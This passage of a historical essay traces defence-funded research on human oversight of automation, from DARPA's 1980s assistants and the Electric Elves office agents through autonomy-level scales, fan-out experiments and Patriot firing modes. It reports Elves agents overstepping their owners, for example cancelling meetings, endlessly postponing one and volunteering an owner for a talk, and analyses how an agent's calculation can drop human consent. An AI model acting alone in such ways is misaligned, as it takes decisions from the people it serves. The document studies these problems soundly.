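In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulated flight, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. DARPA expected faster computers to close that gap, and these mostly arrived. A harder problem was that the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice, because each expert system was designed around its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. But the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft, and by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a working cockpit.

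Battle Management, the Navy's project, did reach its users. One version helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor track ships and prepare plans, and another went to sea. The developers set up a test room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data, but isolated it so that it could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried the software there and sent back corrections. They could question it in ordinary naval language, and it could show how it had reached an answer. By 1987, some tasks that had taken staff 15 hours took the software as little as 90 minutes.

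These results and the contract sums come from the Good Science Project's history, which relies heavily on earlier interviews by the historians Roland and Shiman. It was written for research programme managers and its account of failures is rather lenient, so a Navy source would help to confirm the fifteen-hours figure in particular.

### Why only the vehicle was to act alone

The most likely reason these programmes gave people different roles is that only some of them were built around a person already doing the job. A fighter has a pilot and a fleet has a commander, and in both cases DARPA described the difficulty as too much information and too little time. An assistant could help with that without replacing anyone. The purpose of a robot scout was to have no soldier in it, and a vehicle that needed constant steering would have tied up a soldier somewhere else.

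DARPA's plan roughly sorted its applications into autonomous systems with no operator, "personal associates" for individuals, and systems that served whole staffs. DARPA wanted a mixture because each kind would push a different part of the technology. A driverless vehicle put the most pressure on computer vision, as DARPA's managers intended. Clinton Kelly, who helped to define the three projects, asked vision researchers what they could achieve, found the answers too cautious and added about 20% to their estimates.

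Authority may also have played some part. According to the plan, commanders worried about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, "when rules of engagement may be altered quickly". A scout that only looks raises this worry much less than a machine that recommends targets, although the plan also described autonomous vehicles that would attack. It stated that a defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, because there would be no time for anything else. So DARPA had no general rule that a person must approve the use of force.

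The two services that helped pay for their systems and expected to use them got systems that advised people. The Army, which neither helped pay for its system nor expected to use it, was offered a fully autonomous one. Three projects are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that the eventual users did more than DARPA to keep people in charge.

### An office assistant with a five-minute limit

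An advisory program that waits for a person to decide works well in a headquarters, where somebody is always on duty, but less well for an office worker who may be driving when the question comes. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build a plan together, and either can make a proposal or raise a question. Adjustable autonomy means the system itself changes how much it decides alone, from one decision to the next.

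Several groups were working on adjustable autonomy by the late 1990s, many with civilian uses in mind. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) cites research on Mars missions and oil refineries, as well as LookOut, a calendar assistant designed by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want something done, and then did it, did nothing or asked the user. But it made no allowance for a user who failed to answer, and mixed-initiative systems generally assumed that the person was always available.

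In June 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave nine or ten of its members a software agent each. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how the agents, all called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, tracked their owners using calendars, computer activity and GPS. If an owner seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask what to do, postpone the meeting or tell the others to start. It also ordered lunch by fax and entered its owner in the auctions that decided who would speak at the next research meeting.

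The first version learned from its owner's past answers when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The group therefore added a limit: after five minutes without an answer, Friday would decide for itself. Scerri and colleagues list what happened next:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
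- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give.

Friday began at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where nothing happens without approval. After the five-minute limit passed, it was at level 6 at best, where the system acts unless the human vetoes in time. An owner who hadn't seen the message had no real chance to object.

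### Weighing an error against a delay

The group replaced the fixed limit with what it called a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps such as "ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide". To choose among sequences, Friday estimated the value of each. For the simplest useful one, asking and then deciding alone if no answer comes, the rule is:

V = p × (Q_person − W_reply) + (1 − p) × (Q_agent − W_limit)

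- V is the value of the strategy, in arbitrary points.
- p is the chance that the person answers before the time limit.
- Q_person and Q_agent are the expected values of a decision by the person and by the agent, after allowing for mistakes.
- W_reply is the average cost of the wait when an answer does come in time.
- W_limit is the cost of waiting right up to the limit.

Scerri and colleagues write this as an integral over every possible moment of reply, but it is the same sum.

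Suppose a meeting is due to start and its owner isn't there. A right decision earns 50 points, and a wrong one loses 125. The owner always decides correctly, as the group assumed, so Q_person is 50. Friday is right four times in five, so Q_agent is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 125 = 15. If Friday asks the owner and allows five minutes for a reply, W_reply is 3 and W_limit is 10.

The group found that owners took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, but an hour on a handheld computer. If the owner is equally likely to answer in any minute, the chance of a reply within five minutes is 63% at the desk and 8% on the handheld. Asking is then worth 0.63 × 47 + 0.37 × 5, or about 31.5 points, at the desk, and 0.08 × 47 + 0.92 × 5, or about 8.4, on the handheld. Deciding at once is worth 15 in both cases. Friday should therefore ask when the owner is at the desk and decide at once when the owner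 is using a handheld.

Friday could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask, and, if there was still no answer at the new starting time, decide then. Nobody would be waiting in the room during that time, but the change would annoy people. The table shows the results if the penalty for that annoyance is 5 points, as for an informal chat, or 20, as for a full lecture room.

| Strategy | Owner at desk | Owner on handheld |
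|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, decide after 5 minutes | 31.5 | 8.4 |
| Postpone an informal chat, ask, then decide | 43.3 | 17.7 |
| Postpone a lecture, ask, then decide | 28.3 | 2.7 |

Postponing is best for the chat wherever the owner is. For the lecture, if the owner is at the desk, Friday should ask, and otherwise it should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues show that no strategy is best in every situation, so a fixed five-minute limit was bound to fail in some. They also show that if the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting for ever. A time limit makes sense only when conditions get worse, for example because the harm starts to grow faster.

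In the real system, the group calculated the best action for each of about 2,800 situations that could arise around a single meeting. A typical policy was to ask the owner five minutes before the start, wait at the start time, and postpone by 15 minutes if the owner was still missing five minutes later. Friday could never postpone a meeting more than three times. For the speaker auctions, where situations varied little, the group found that three lines of code did about as well as the full calculation.

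### What the Elves' owners put up with

According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four kinds of blunder happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly about as minor as asking a few minutes too early. Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which the agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 monitored meetings in seven months of 2000 and say that about half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, so the two papers must have counted differently. The users were the designers and their colleagues, who had reasons to be patient.

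Some owners began to arrive early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. They also disliked having their location on a web page. They wanted some decisions kept out of Friday's calculation, so the group let them set constraints that Friday had to follow even when breaking them would score more points. Some owners barred it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations, even if waiting for an answer would cause problems.

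Those constraints matter because the formula treats the owner only as a slow source of better decisions and gives no weight to consent itself. When the group raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked its owner more often, but past a certain point it asked less and acted alone. That is sensible for a staff meeting, but in a weapon the same calculation would remove the person when the decision was most urgent, unless someone had made that person's approval mandatory. The questions that owners made compulsory look much like the permission prompts of today's AI agents, though the resemblance doesn't show that one led to the other.

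DARPA funded the work under award F30602-98-2-0108, which both papers acknowledge. The Air Force's laboratory at Rome, New York, managed the award, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research contributed a grant. The Information Sciences Institute says the DARPA money came from the Control of Agent-Based Systems programme. The military purpose was also public. *Electric Elves*, an early paper on the project by Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, already mentions forming teams of military units and equipment.

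Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, recall that the DARPA-funded project was meant to study how software agents coordinate as a team, and that adjustable autonomy, privacy and office manners turned up as unexpected problems. The question of when an agent should ask a person arose from the cancelled meetings, not from DARPA's aims in funding the project.

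DARPA liked the Elves enough to want a version for its own staff. Access to officials' calendars was an obvious difficulty, so the researchers instead offered the Travel Elves, which monitored trips. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) concede in *Beyond the elves* that with this version "things did not go exactly as planned".

### CALO and Siri

DARPA's next office assistant, CALO ("Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"), was a much bigger project. It ran from 2003 to 2008 under SRI International, a California research institute, with many universities as partners. CALO was supposed to learn from its user how to sort email, prepare for meetings and manage a schedule. In 2007 SRI spun off a company, Siri, to build a voice assistant for phones. Apple bought Siri in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone the following year.

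Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's founders, had been a leading engineer on CALO, so people as well as money connect a defence programme to a product that millions of civilians used. Chalupsky and colleagues, writing about the Elves, compare their system with an agent architecture that Cheyer had earlier helped to design at SRI. The case that ideas about autonomy also passed from defence research to Siri is weaker. The early Siri mostly responded to requests, so its user was already there to answer, and it had little use for a theory of what to do when nobody replies.

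### Telesurgery

Defence money helped to spread plain teleoperation in surgery. In the late 1980s, engineers at SRI began developing a system that let a surgeon at a console move instruments inside the patient through motor-driven arms, much as Goertz's operators had handled radioactive material. The National Institutes of Health, a civilian agency, funded the early work. DARPA then supported it, hoping that surgeons could operate on wounded soldiers from a safe distance. Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, licensed SRI's technology and developed the da Vinci system, which American regulators cleared for abdominal surgery in 2000.

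Hospitals adopted the remote-surgery console, but the surgeon usually sits in the same room as the patient. The benefit is fine, steady movement through small cuts. The instruments follow the surgeon's hands, so the machine makes no decisions for the surgeon to approve. This keeps responsibility clear, but the design owes as much to the nuclear laboratories' mechanical arms and to civilian medical funding as to DARPA.

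Surgeons can operate over long distances if the link is good enough. In September 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a rival system and a dedicated fibre-optic line with a lag of about 0.15 seconds. In the crossover model, adding this lag to an operator's own delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the limit of stable steering from about 5.2 to 3.5 radians per second, which a careful surgeon can manage. A field hospital might have to use a geostationary satellite link, which adds at least half a second and lowers the limit to below 2 radians per second.

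## Experiments on supervising machines and the case against levels, 1983 to 2015

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation that leaves people to supervise a machine tends to make their remaining work harder. Someone who supervises an automatic chemical plant may go for weeks without touching the controls, whereas a surgeon at a da Vinci console gets practice from every operation, because the instruments move only when the surgeon does.

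Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the awkward ones to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and a good sense of how the plant is behaving. People develop both by running the plant, which operators no longer do. Because they take over only when something has gone wrong, they also need more skill than their predecessors. Bainbridge concluded that the best automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

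Watching is no easier. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations, but drew on defence research for the half-hour limit. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth, who had studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. The MIT group had predicted in the 1970s that automation would make the functions left to people more demanding, and Bainbridge explained why.

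### Four functions instead of one scale

If automation can take away the practice and knowledge a person needs, a designer has to choose which parts of a job to automate. The ten-level scale of 1978 helps little with that choice, because it rates a whole decision with a single number. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

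In a drone search for a missing boat, software could point the camera at anything that looks like a hull (acquiring information), calculate where the boat has probably drifted (analysis), rank the places worth visiting (decision) and fly the drone to one of them (action). A coastguard might automate the camera, the drift calculation and the flying almost completely but have an officer choose where to go, an arrangement that no single number describes well.

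Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level for each function and then ask how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill. If the effects were acceptable, designers would then ask how reliable the automation was and what the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Parasuraman and his colleagues were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the handling of information, especially where mistakes could have serious consequences.

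The new model kept the ten levels, but level 6 no longer requires that the person have plenty of time to object. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) gives the later wording, in which the computer allows "a limited amount of time to veto an action". Under this wording, the half second that a C-RAM operator has is enough for level 6.

### What happens when the automation fails

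Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators, gave researchers a way to measure some of what Bainbridge had described. She defined situation awareness as noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An experimenter can measure it by freezing a simulation without warning and asking the operator questions about the simulated situation.

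In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose routes with an expert system that automated the decision to varying degrees, and then made the system fail. People who had been working under full automation were slower to decide by themselves. They had noticed about as much as the others but understood less of it. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* restates the finding and complains that "a whole generation of research has been forgotten" as the field moved from automation to autonomy.

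David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley tested different levels of automation for remote arms in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000). Their operators used a simulated robot to handle nuclear material, the job for which Goertz had built the first master–slave arms. The researchers also simulated faults, which operators had to find and correct before the robot could resume automatic operation. The study measured performance, situation awareness and how hard operators felt they were working. Higher automation improved performance and reduced workload in normal operation, but it made recovery worse after a failure.

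The laboratory results match Bainbridge's prediction, but the experiments can't reproduce months of lost practice. Over an hour or two, people lose track of the situation but keep their skills. The results therefore probably understate the problem for a supervisor who has not steered anything since training.

Chen and colleagues, writing for the Army Research Laboratory, collected other measurements of how badly people monitor machines. Mumaw and colleagues (2001) found that pilots noticed 1 in 32 unexpected mode changes in cockpit automation. Muthard and Wickens (2002) found that pilots noticed about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise an automatically generated flight plan. Manzey and colleagues (2008) gave people a fault-diagnosis aid that was occasionally wrong, and about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's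 suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

It would be natural to conclude that people trust machines too much, but the same review has plenty of evidence of the opposite. In principle, an operator should overrule the machine whenever

P(operator is right) > P(machine is right)

and people judge both sides of this badly. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) found that the order of events could reverse the error. People who looked at a scene and decided for themselves before they saw the computer's answer tended to stick to their own answer, even when it was the worse one. People who saw the scene and the computer's answer together leaned on the computer too much. One explanation is that both groups were saving effort, since it takes work to reopen a decision and also to make one from scratch.

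Some people also want to stay in control for its own sake. Beck and colleagues (2007) tested people who knew that an automatic target detector was better than they were, and 84% of them still tended not to use it.

Better automation doesn't remove the difficulty. Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. But operators of very reliable aids are the most likely to follow a rare piece of bad advice, because they have stopped expecting it. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley calls this the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what is happening and be able to take over. Endsley was the Air Force's chief scientist from 2013 to 2015, so this research had an advocate near the top of a service that wanted more autonomy.

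### One person, several robots

The armed services wanted each operator to supervise more vehicles, which leaves less attention for each one. Fan-out is the number of robots or agents one person can supervise at once. Researchers usually estimate it from two times:

FO = NT/IT + 1

- FO is the fan-out.
- NT is the neglect time, for which a robot can work usefully without attention.
- IT is the interaction time, which the operator needs to check the robot and give it new instructions.

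If a robot can work alone for NT seconds and then needs IT seconds of attention, the operator can deal with NT/IT other robots while it works. Counting the robot itself, the fan-out is NT/IT + 1. For a robot that works alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 180/30 + 1 = 7. Seven interactions of 30 seconds take 210 seconds, which is how long each robot takes to work and receive its next instructions.

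Nobody can switch between robots instantly, however. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who was then at MIT, and several colleagues added waiting time (WT), which includes the time an operator takes to work out what a robot has been doing:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the fan-out falls from 7 to 180/60 + 1 = 4. Waiting also reduces the benefit of a better control panel. If a new panel halves the interaction time to 15 seconds, the fan-out rises from 7 to 13 without waiting, but only from 4 to 5 with the 30-second wait. An engineer who wants one person to run more robots might therefore gain more by helping that person catch up quickly than by speeding up the commands.

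The formula uses averages, so its results are too optimistic when all the robots need help at the same moment. It also doesn't account for the quality of the supervision. Dan Olsen and Bart Wood tested a closely related formula in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people carry out a search with 18 simulated robots. With the most autonomous type, people could use about nine robots in open surroundings and five in cluttered ones.

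Chen and colleagues describe many attempts to find the limit for other tasks:

- Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect missiles in flight while messages interrupted them. They could manage up to 16 before their performance got worse, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers handle well. Short of time, they often chose a missile that would do the job but was not the best one.
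- Miller (2004) modelled an operator who had only to authorise the release of weapons at targets that drones had found. At the expected density of targets, 13 drones were too many.
- Galster and colleagues (2006) gave people four, six or eight drones. They mostly picked the right targets, but they did worse at a second monitoring task when they had eight. The number of targets affected how hard they felt they were working more than the number of drones did.
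- Trouvain and Wolf (2002) used two, four or eight ground robots for inspections. People completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight. Even with four, the robots spent more than twice as long waiting for a person as they had with two.
- Wang and colleagues (2009) had people search for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots, choosing the routes and working the cameras. People found the most victims with eight.

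The fan-out figures range from about 4 to 16, mainly because the tasks are so different. A missile flies itself, whereas the search robots needed someone to plan every route. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a description of the task. All of these figures come from simulations or models.

Two Army experiments suggest that even a small number of vehicles can be too many if the operator has other work. Chen and Joyner (2009) had people act as a vehicle's gunner while looking after a ground robot and handling occasional radio messages. They performed worse when they had too much to do at once, and better when the robot could mostly drive itself. In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues had people search for targets with a drone and two ground robots, one of which they had to drive. People tended to neglect the self-driving robot in favour of the drone, although the robot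 was just as effective, so an operator formally supervising three vehicles may in practice use only one.

### Consent and veto

Requiring frequent human approval limits fan-out. Suppose the robot in the example could work alone for 180 seconds, but a rule requires a person to approve something every 60 seconds. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 60/30 + 1 = 3 instead of 7, and making the robot more capable won't raise it. Approvals alone overloaded Miller's operator. A service that wants one person to run a dozen aircraft therefore has a strong reason to replace approval with a veto.

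Researchers call these two arrangements management by consent, which keeps the human in the loop, and management by exception, which puts the human on the loop. Chen and colleagues report a survey by Olson and Sarter (1998) in which most airline pilots preferred management by consent in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred management by exception when they were under time pressure, had a heavy workload, or faced a task that was complicated or unimportant.

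The experiments don't settle which is better:

- Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared the two with one, two or four drones. Consent gave the best situation awareness, the fewest wasted missiles and the best survival of the drones. But when the automation was 95% reliable, people working by consent felt busier than people working by exception, because they double-checked its proposals.
- Ruff and colleagues (2004) then tried a system that proposed new routes and identified targets. This time consent was not significantly better, and people hardly used the automation at all. Time pressure made people feel busier under exception but not under consent, the opposite of what the researchers expected.
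- Cummings and Mitchell (2006) used four drones. When plans changed often, people did worst under an arrangement close to consent, as they could not take in all the information and decide what to do first. Under exception they had a better grasp of the current situation, but they destroyed more targets by mistake than with less automation.

A pilot who has to approve everything may also approve things without understanding them. In a later simulation by Olson and Sarter (2001), pilots short of time often consented to a proposal without noticing conflicts in it, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Approval therefore does not reliably produce better decisions than a veto. The stronger case for requiring approval is that someone should have authority over the act, which these experiments did not try to measure.

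### How the services came to rate autonomy

In the 2000s several defence organisations wanted a scale they could use for planning and buying vehicles. Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory proposed one for drones in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). The scale ran from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, a fully autonomous one. At level 3 a drone could cope with faults and unexpected events as they happened, and at level 6 a group of drones could cooperate.

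Clough's scale has the same top number as Sheridan and Verplank's but measures something else. Theirs describes who decides and who finds out about the decision, while Clough's mostly describes what the aircraft can do. A drone can therefore move up several levels on Clough's scale without any change in who must approve a strike. The two scales are easy to confuse, and a manager who reads "level 6" in a plan could take it to mean either that drones will cooperate or that the operator has only a veto.

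Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) was an attempt to create a common vocabulary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, led the working group from 2003, and defence agencies and their contractors took part. ALFUS rates a system on three axes: mission complexity, difficulty of the surroundings, and independence from people. A robot that crosses an empty car park by itself scores high on independence but low on the other two, so its makers can't claim that it is as autonomous as a robot that crosses a battlefield with a little help.

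This improved on a single number, and because NIST took part, the result was not purely a military product. But the human axis measures how little the robot depends on people, so a designer who wants a higher score has a reason to reduce the human's part, as with the Army's driving tests.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

The strongest attack on these scales came from the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board. Its task force of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force's report, recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

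They called the studies "counter-productive" because they concentrated on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. They also had more specific objections:

1. A vehicle performs many functions at once. It may navigate by itself while a person chooses its targets, so it can be at several levels at the same moment.
2. The division of work changes during a mission. Take-off, patrol and landing may each need a different one.
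3. Levels look like rungs on a ladder. Program managers turned them into schedules, with a higher level as the next milestone, whether or not it would help anyone to do the job.
4. Engineers who aim at a level tend to neglect the displays that let operators see what the machine is doing. The resulting machine is brittle, meaning that it works in expected conditions and fails badly in others, and the services have to add staff to make up for it.

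The Defense Science Board blamed much of this on popular versions of Sheridan's early work. In the board's view, that work had supplied a vocabulary for describing a mission at a given moment, not a development plan. Sheridan later agreed, writing in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020).

The Board described Sheridan's early work as work for NASA, but the Navy had paid for the ten levels. The Pentagon's advisers seem to have lost track of where the levels came from. Their account is still good evidence that defence money spread the convention, because it describes the services, and even groups within one service, making "significant investments of time and money" in definitions of autonomy. By 2012 the services were deliberately commissioning scales.

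The department had asked the task force to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and the task force did not argue for tighter human control. One of its complaints about levels was that they encouraged fears of machines acting without limits. It wanted commanders to understand that people supervise every system to some degree. That is true but not very reassuring, because a pilot who notices one mode change in 32 is also supervising to some degree.

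Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, backed the Board and added their own reasons. They were not entirely independent of it, since one of them, David Woods, had written several of the works it cited. They distinguished two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers were fairly self-sufficient but not very self-directed, because a mistake would have been so expensive that their controllers let them do less than they could. Such machines don't fit well on a single scale. The dangerous machines are those with a lot of freedom and not enough competence.

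Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels treat work as if a computer could take over one piece and leave the others unchanged. Automating a task usually creates new work, such as checking the computer and telling it what has changed. They think a useful machine has to be a good colleague, letting people see what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Their criticism of "strong silent automation" is very close to Bainbridge's.

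### What the Board proposed instead

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to assign each mental task explicitly to a person, a computer or both, and then to examine the result in three ways.

The first is by rank, since a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and software can help each of them. The Board thought the services had concentrated on steering vehicles and neglected planning and analysis at higher ranks.

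Roles can also be divided by time, with people and computers exchanging them as the mission goes on. Before take-off, software might plan a route and record which decisions the commander is willing to delegate. During the flight it might watch for signs that the plan no longer fits the situation, and later it might sort the data and land the aircraft.

The Board also asked designers to consider five trade-offs, which it illustrated partly with the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft for surveillance and strikes.

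| Trade-off | What can go wrong | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle | Planners expected 20 continuous drone patrols, but demand rose to 85, and one patrol could need 170 people |
| Efficiency or thoroughness in planning | The system follows a plan that no longer fits | None from the Predator |
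| Central or distributed control | Coordination takes too many people | None from the Predator |
| Local detail or the wider picture | People have more data than they can use | Predator data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | Automating take-off and landing could have saved 30% of the Predator's operating costs |

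While laboratories studied fan-out, the number of drones one person could supervise, the services were using 170 people to support a single patrol, most of whom were not flying aircraft. Fan-out covers only the operator at the controls, not the analysts and maintenance crews, whose work may grow with every extra aircraft.

The Board applied its approach to a small drone, which soldiers often operated in pairs, with one person flying it and the other watching the video. Existing software could plan the flight and pick out objects of interest, so one person working part-time could give the drone a mission and wait for an alert. This would save labour, but it would also turn an active pilot into a person waiting for an alarm, a job that Bainbridge thought people did badly. The Board's example does not address this problem.

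The framework is also much harder to use than a numbered level. It gives designers good questions but does not tell them how to weigh brittleness against cost. It has no equivalent of the step from consent at level 5 to veto at level 6. A careful designer could record which of the two applies to each function, but the five trade-offs do not prompt this.

### The case for keeping levels

People who defended levels mostly accepted that nobody should use them as a development schedule. They argued that designers still have to decide how much to automate, and that levels help them compare the options and predict what will happen to the operator.

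The best evidence for this is a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They combined 18 experiments and ranked the automation in each by how much it did and how far along the four functions it reached. More automation generally improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it hurt situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. If that is right, designers can use levels to help identify where the danger begins, as well as to label systems.

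Endsley also kept levels, treating the level of autonomy as one of several choices a designer makes about human oversight, along with which functions to automate and when. This seems the most sensible position. Most of the Board's objections are to giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission, and they are much weaker when the level describes a single function at a particular moment, as the 2000 model allowed.

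The remaining objection is that predictions based on levels need a lot of data on how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning raise it in reply to Kaber's defence of levels, and they point out that researchers have been asking for such data since 1951. That year Paul Fitts, who had earlier run the Army Air Forces' psychology branch, and several colleagues published a list of what people and machines each do best. More than thirty years later, a reviewer named Price found that methods for dividing work between people and machines still required data that nobody had.

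Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators and did not find the trade-off between routine performance and recovery. Most experiments that show it use simpler tasks and less experienced people. The trade-off may therefore be weaker in real control rooms, where operators have thorough training and several colleagues beside them. Drone operators and office workers with automated assistants often have neither the training nor the colleagues.

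The Pentagon did not really choose between the two sides. In November 2015 the Air Force's new chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, told a committee of Congress that the service's research laboratory embraced the Board's framework. In the same testimony, *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (Zacharias, 2015), he also welcomed "flexible levels of autonomy", which kept the word "levels" but used it for a setting that would change during a mission with the operator's workload and the system's competence. Endsley, his predecessor, had set out that idea in an Air Force report published that summer.

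### Where the money went in 2015

The Pentagon's spending gives some idea of whether it took the human side seriously. Jon Bornstein led the group that coordinated research on autonomy across the department. A pie chart by Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, divides up the $149 million that the President's budget for 2015 included for this research. If the chart's labels and sums are in the same order, the division was as follows:

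| Area | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction and collaboration between people and autonomous systems | 73 | 49% |
| Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | 51 | 34% |
| Teams of autonomous systems | 13 | 9% |
| Testing and verification | 9 | 6% |
| General | 3 | 2% |

Nearly half is a surprisingly large share, given how often the Board and its allies complained that engineers neglected the operator. It suggests that researchers who cared about supervision had won the argument over the research budget, at least for that year. But the budget was small compared with the $750 million a year that Charles Shoemaker had reported for robotics-related work in 2004. The chart covers science and technology but not vehicle purchases, where the Board had found most of the bad decisions.

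"Interaction" also covered much more than oversight. Bornstein lists machines that understand speech and gestures, ways for people and machines to share an understanding of their surroundings, and the study of when people trust a machine too much or too little. One project let an operator direct several vehicles by "calling a play", as a coach does, and then adjust the details or take manual control. Play-calling reduces the interaction time in the fan-out formula, so it helps both the operator and the manager who wants fewer operators.

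Both aims appear in Bornstein's briefing, which lists manpower savings first among its reasons for the research. The stated challenge for the $51 million area was to "greatly reduce the need for human interventions" while still allowing people and machines to work as a team.

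## How rules of engagement were built into weapons and robots, 1980s to 2012

Researchers could advise the armed services on how much of a task to automate, but commanders use rules of engagement to decide which uses of a weapon need a person's approval. From the 1980s, engineers turned some of these rules into settings on air-defence systems, and later into software for armed robots.

### What the rules contain

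Rules of engagement usually cover the target's identity, the area, the time, the approval a unit needs and its right to defend itself. The table shows how an invented set of orders for an air-defence battery might become settings on a machine.

| Subject | Order | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fire only at aircraft that are clearly hostile | The speeds, heights and radio replies that count as hostile |
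| Area | Do not fire into the corridor that returning aircraft use | Boundaries on the radar map |
| Time | The corridor is open from 22:00 to 04:00 | Start and end times for those boundaries |
| Approval | Ask headquarters before firing at an aircraft | A lock on the launcher until headquarters agrees |
| Self-defence | Fire without asking at a missile that is about to hit the battery | A class of targets that the lock does not cover |

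The self-defence order is an exception to the approval order, so whether the machine needs approval can depend on how it tells a missile from an aircraft.

Rules of engagement are separate from the law of war, which consists of treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions, and custom, and binds all sides. Rules of engagement are one side's orders for a particular operation, and a commander can change them overnight. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter. For example, the law allows attacks on sleeping enemy soldiers, but a commander may forbid such attacks during peace talks. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, a manual on air defence, makes commanders responsible for ensuring that soldiers obey both the law and the rules.

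### Approval and veto on the Patriot

The Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as the US Army's first fully automated air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computers classify them, and a small crew in a van supervises.

A Patriot crew can choose between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target but cannot launch until an operator presses a button, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Changing the setting from semi-automatic to automatic moves the system from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

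Identification has its own setting, automatic or manual, so a crew that must approve every launch may still depend on the computer to identify the target. That identification affects which rules apply. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes the rules for ballistic missiles as very clear, because crews can respond rapidly. The rules are different for aircraft, which move more slowly.

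Armed drones raised the same choice between approval and veto. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, cite an article from an Air Force journal of 2003 that listed three ways to keep somebody accountable:

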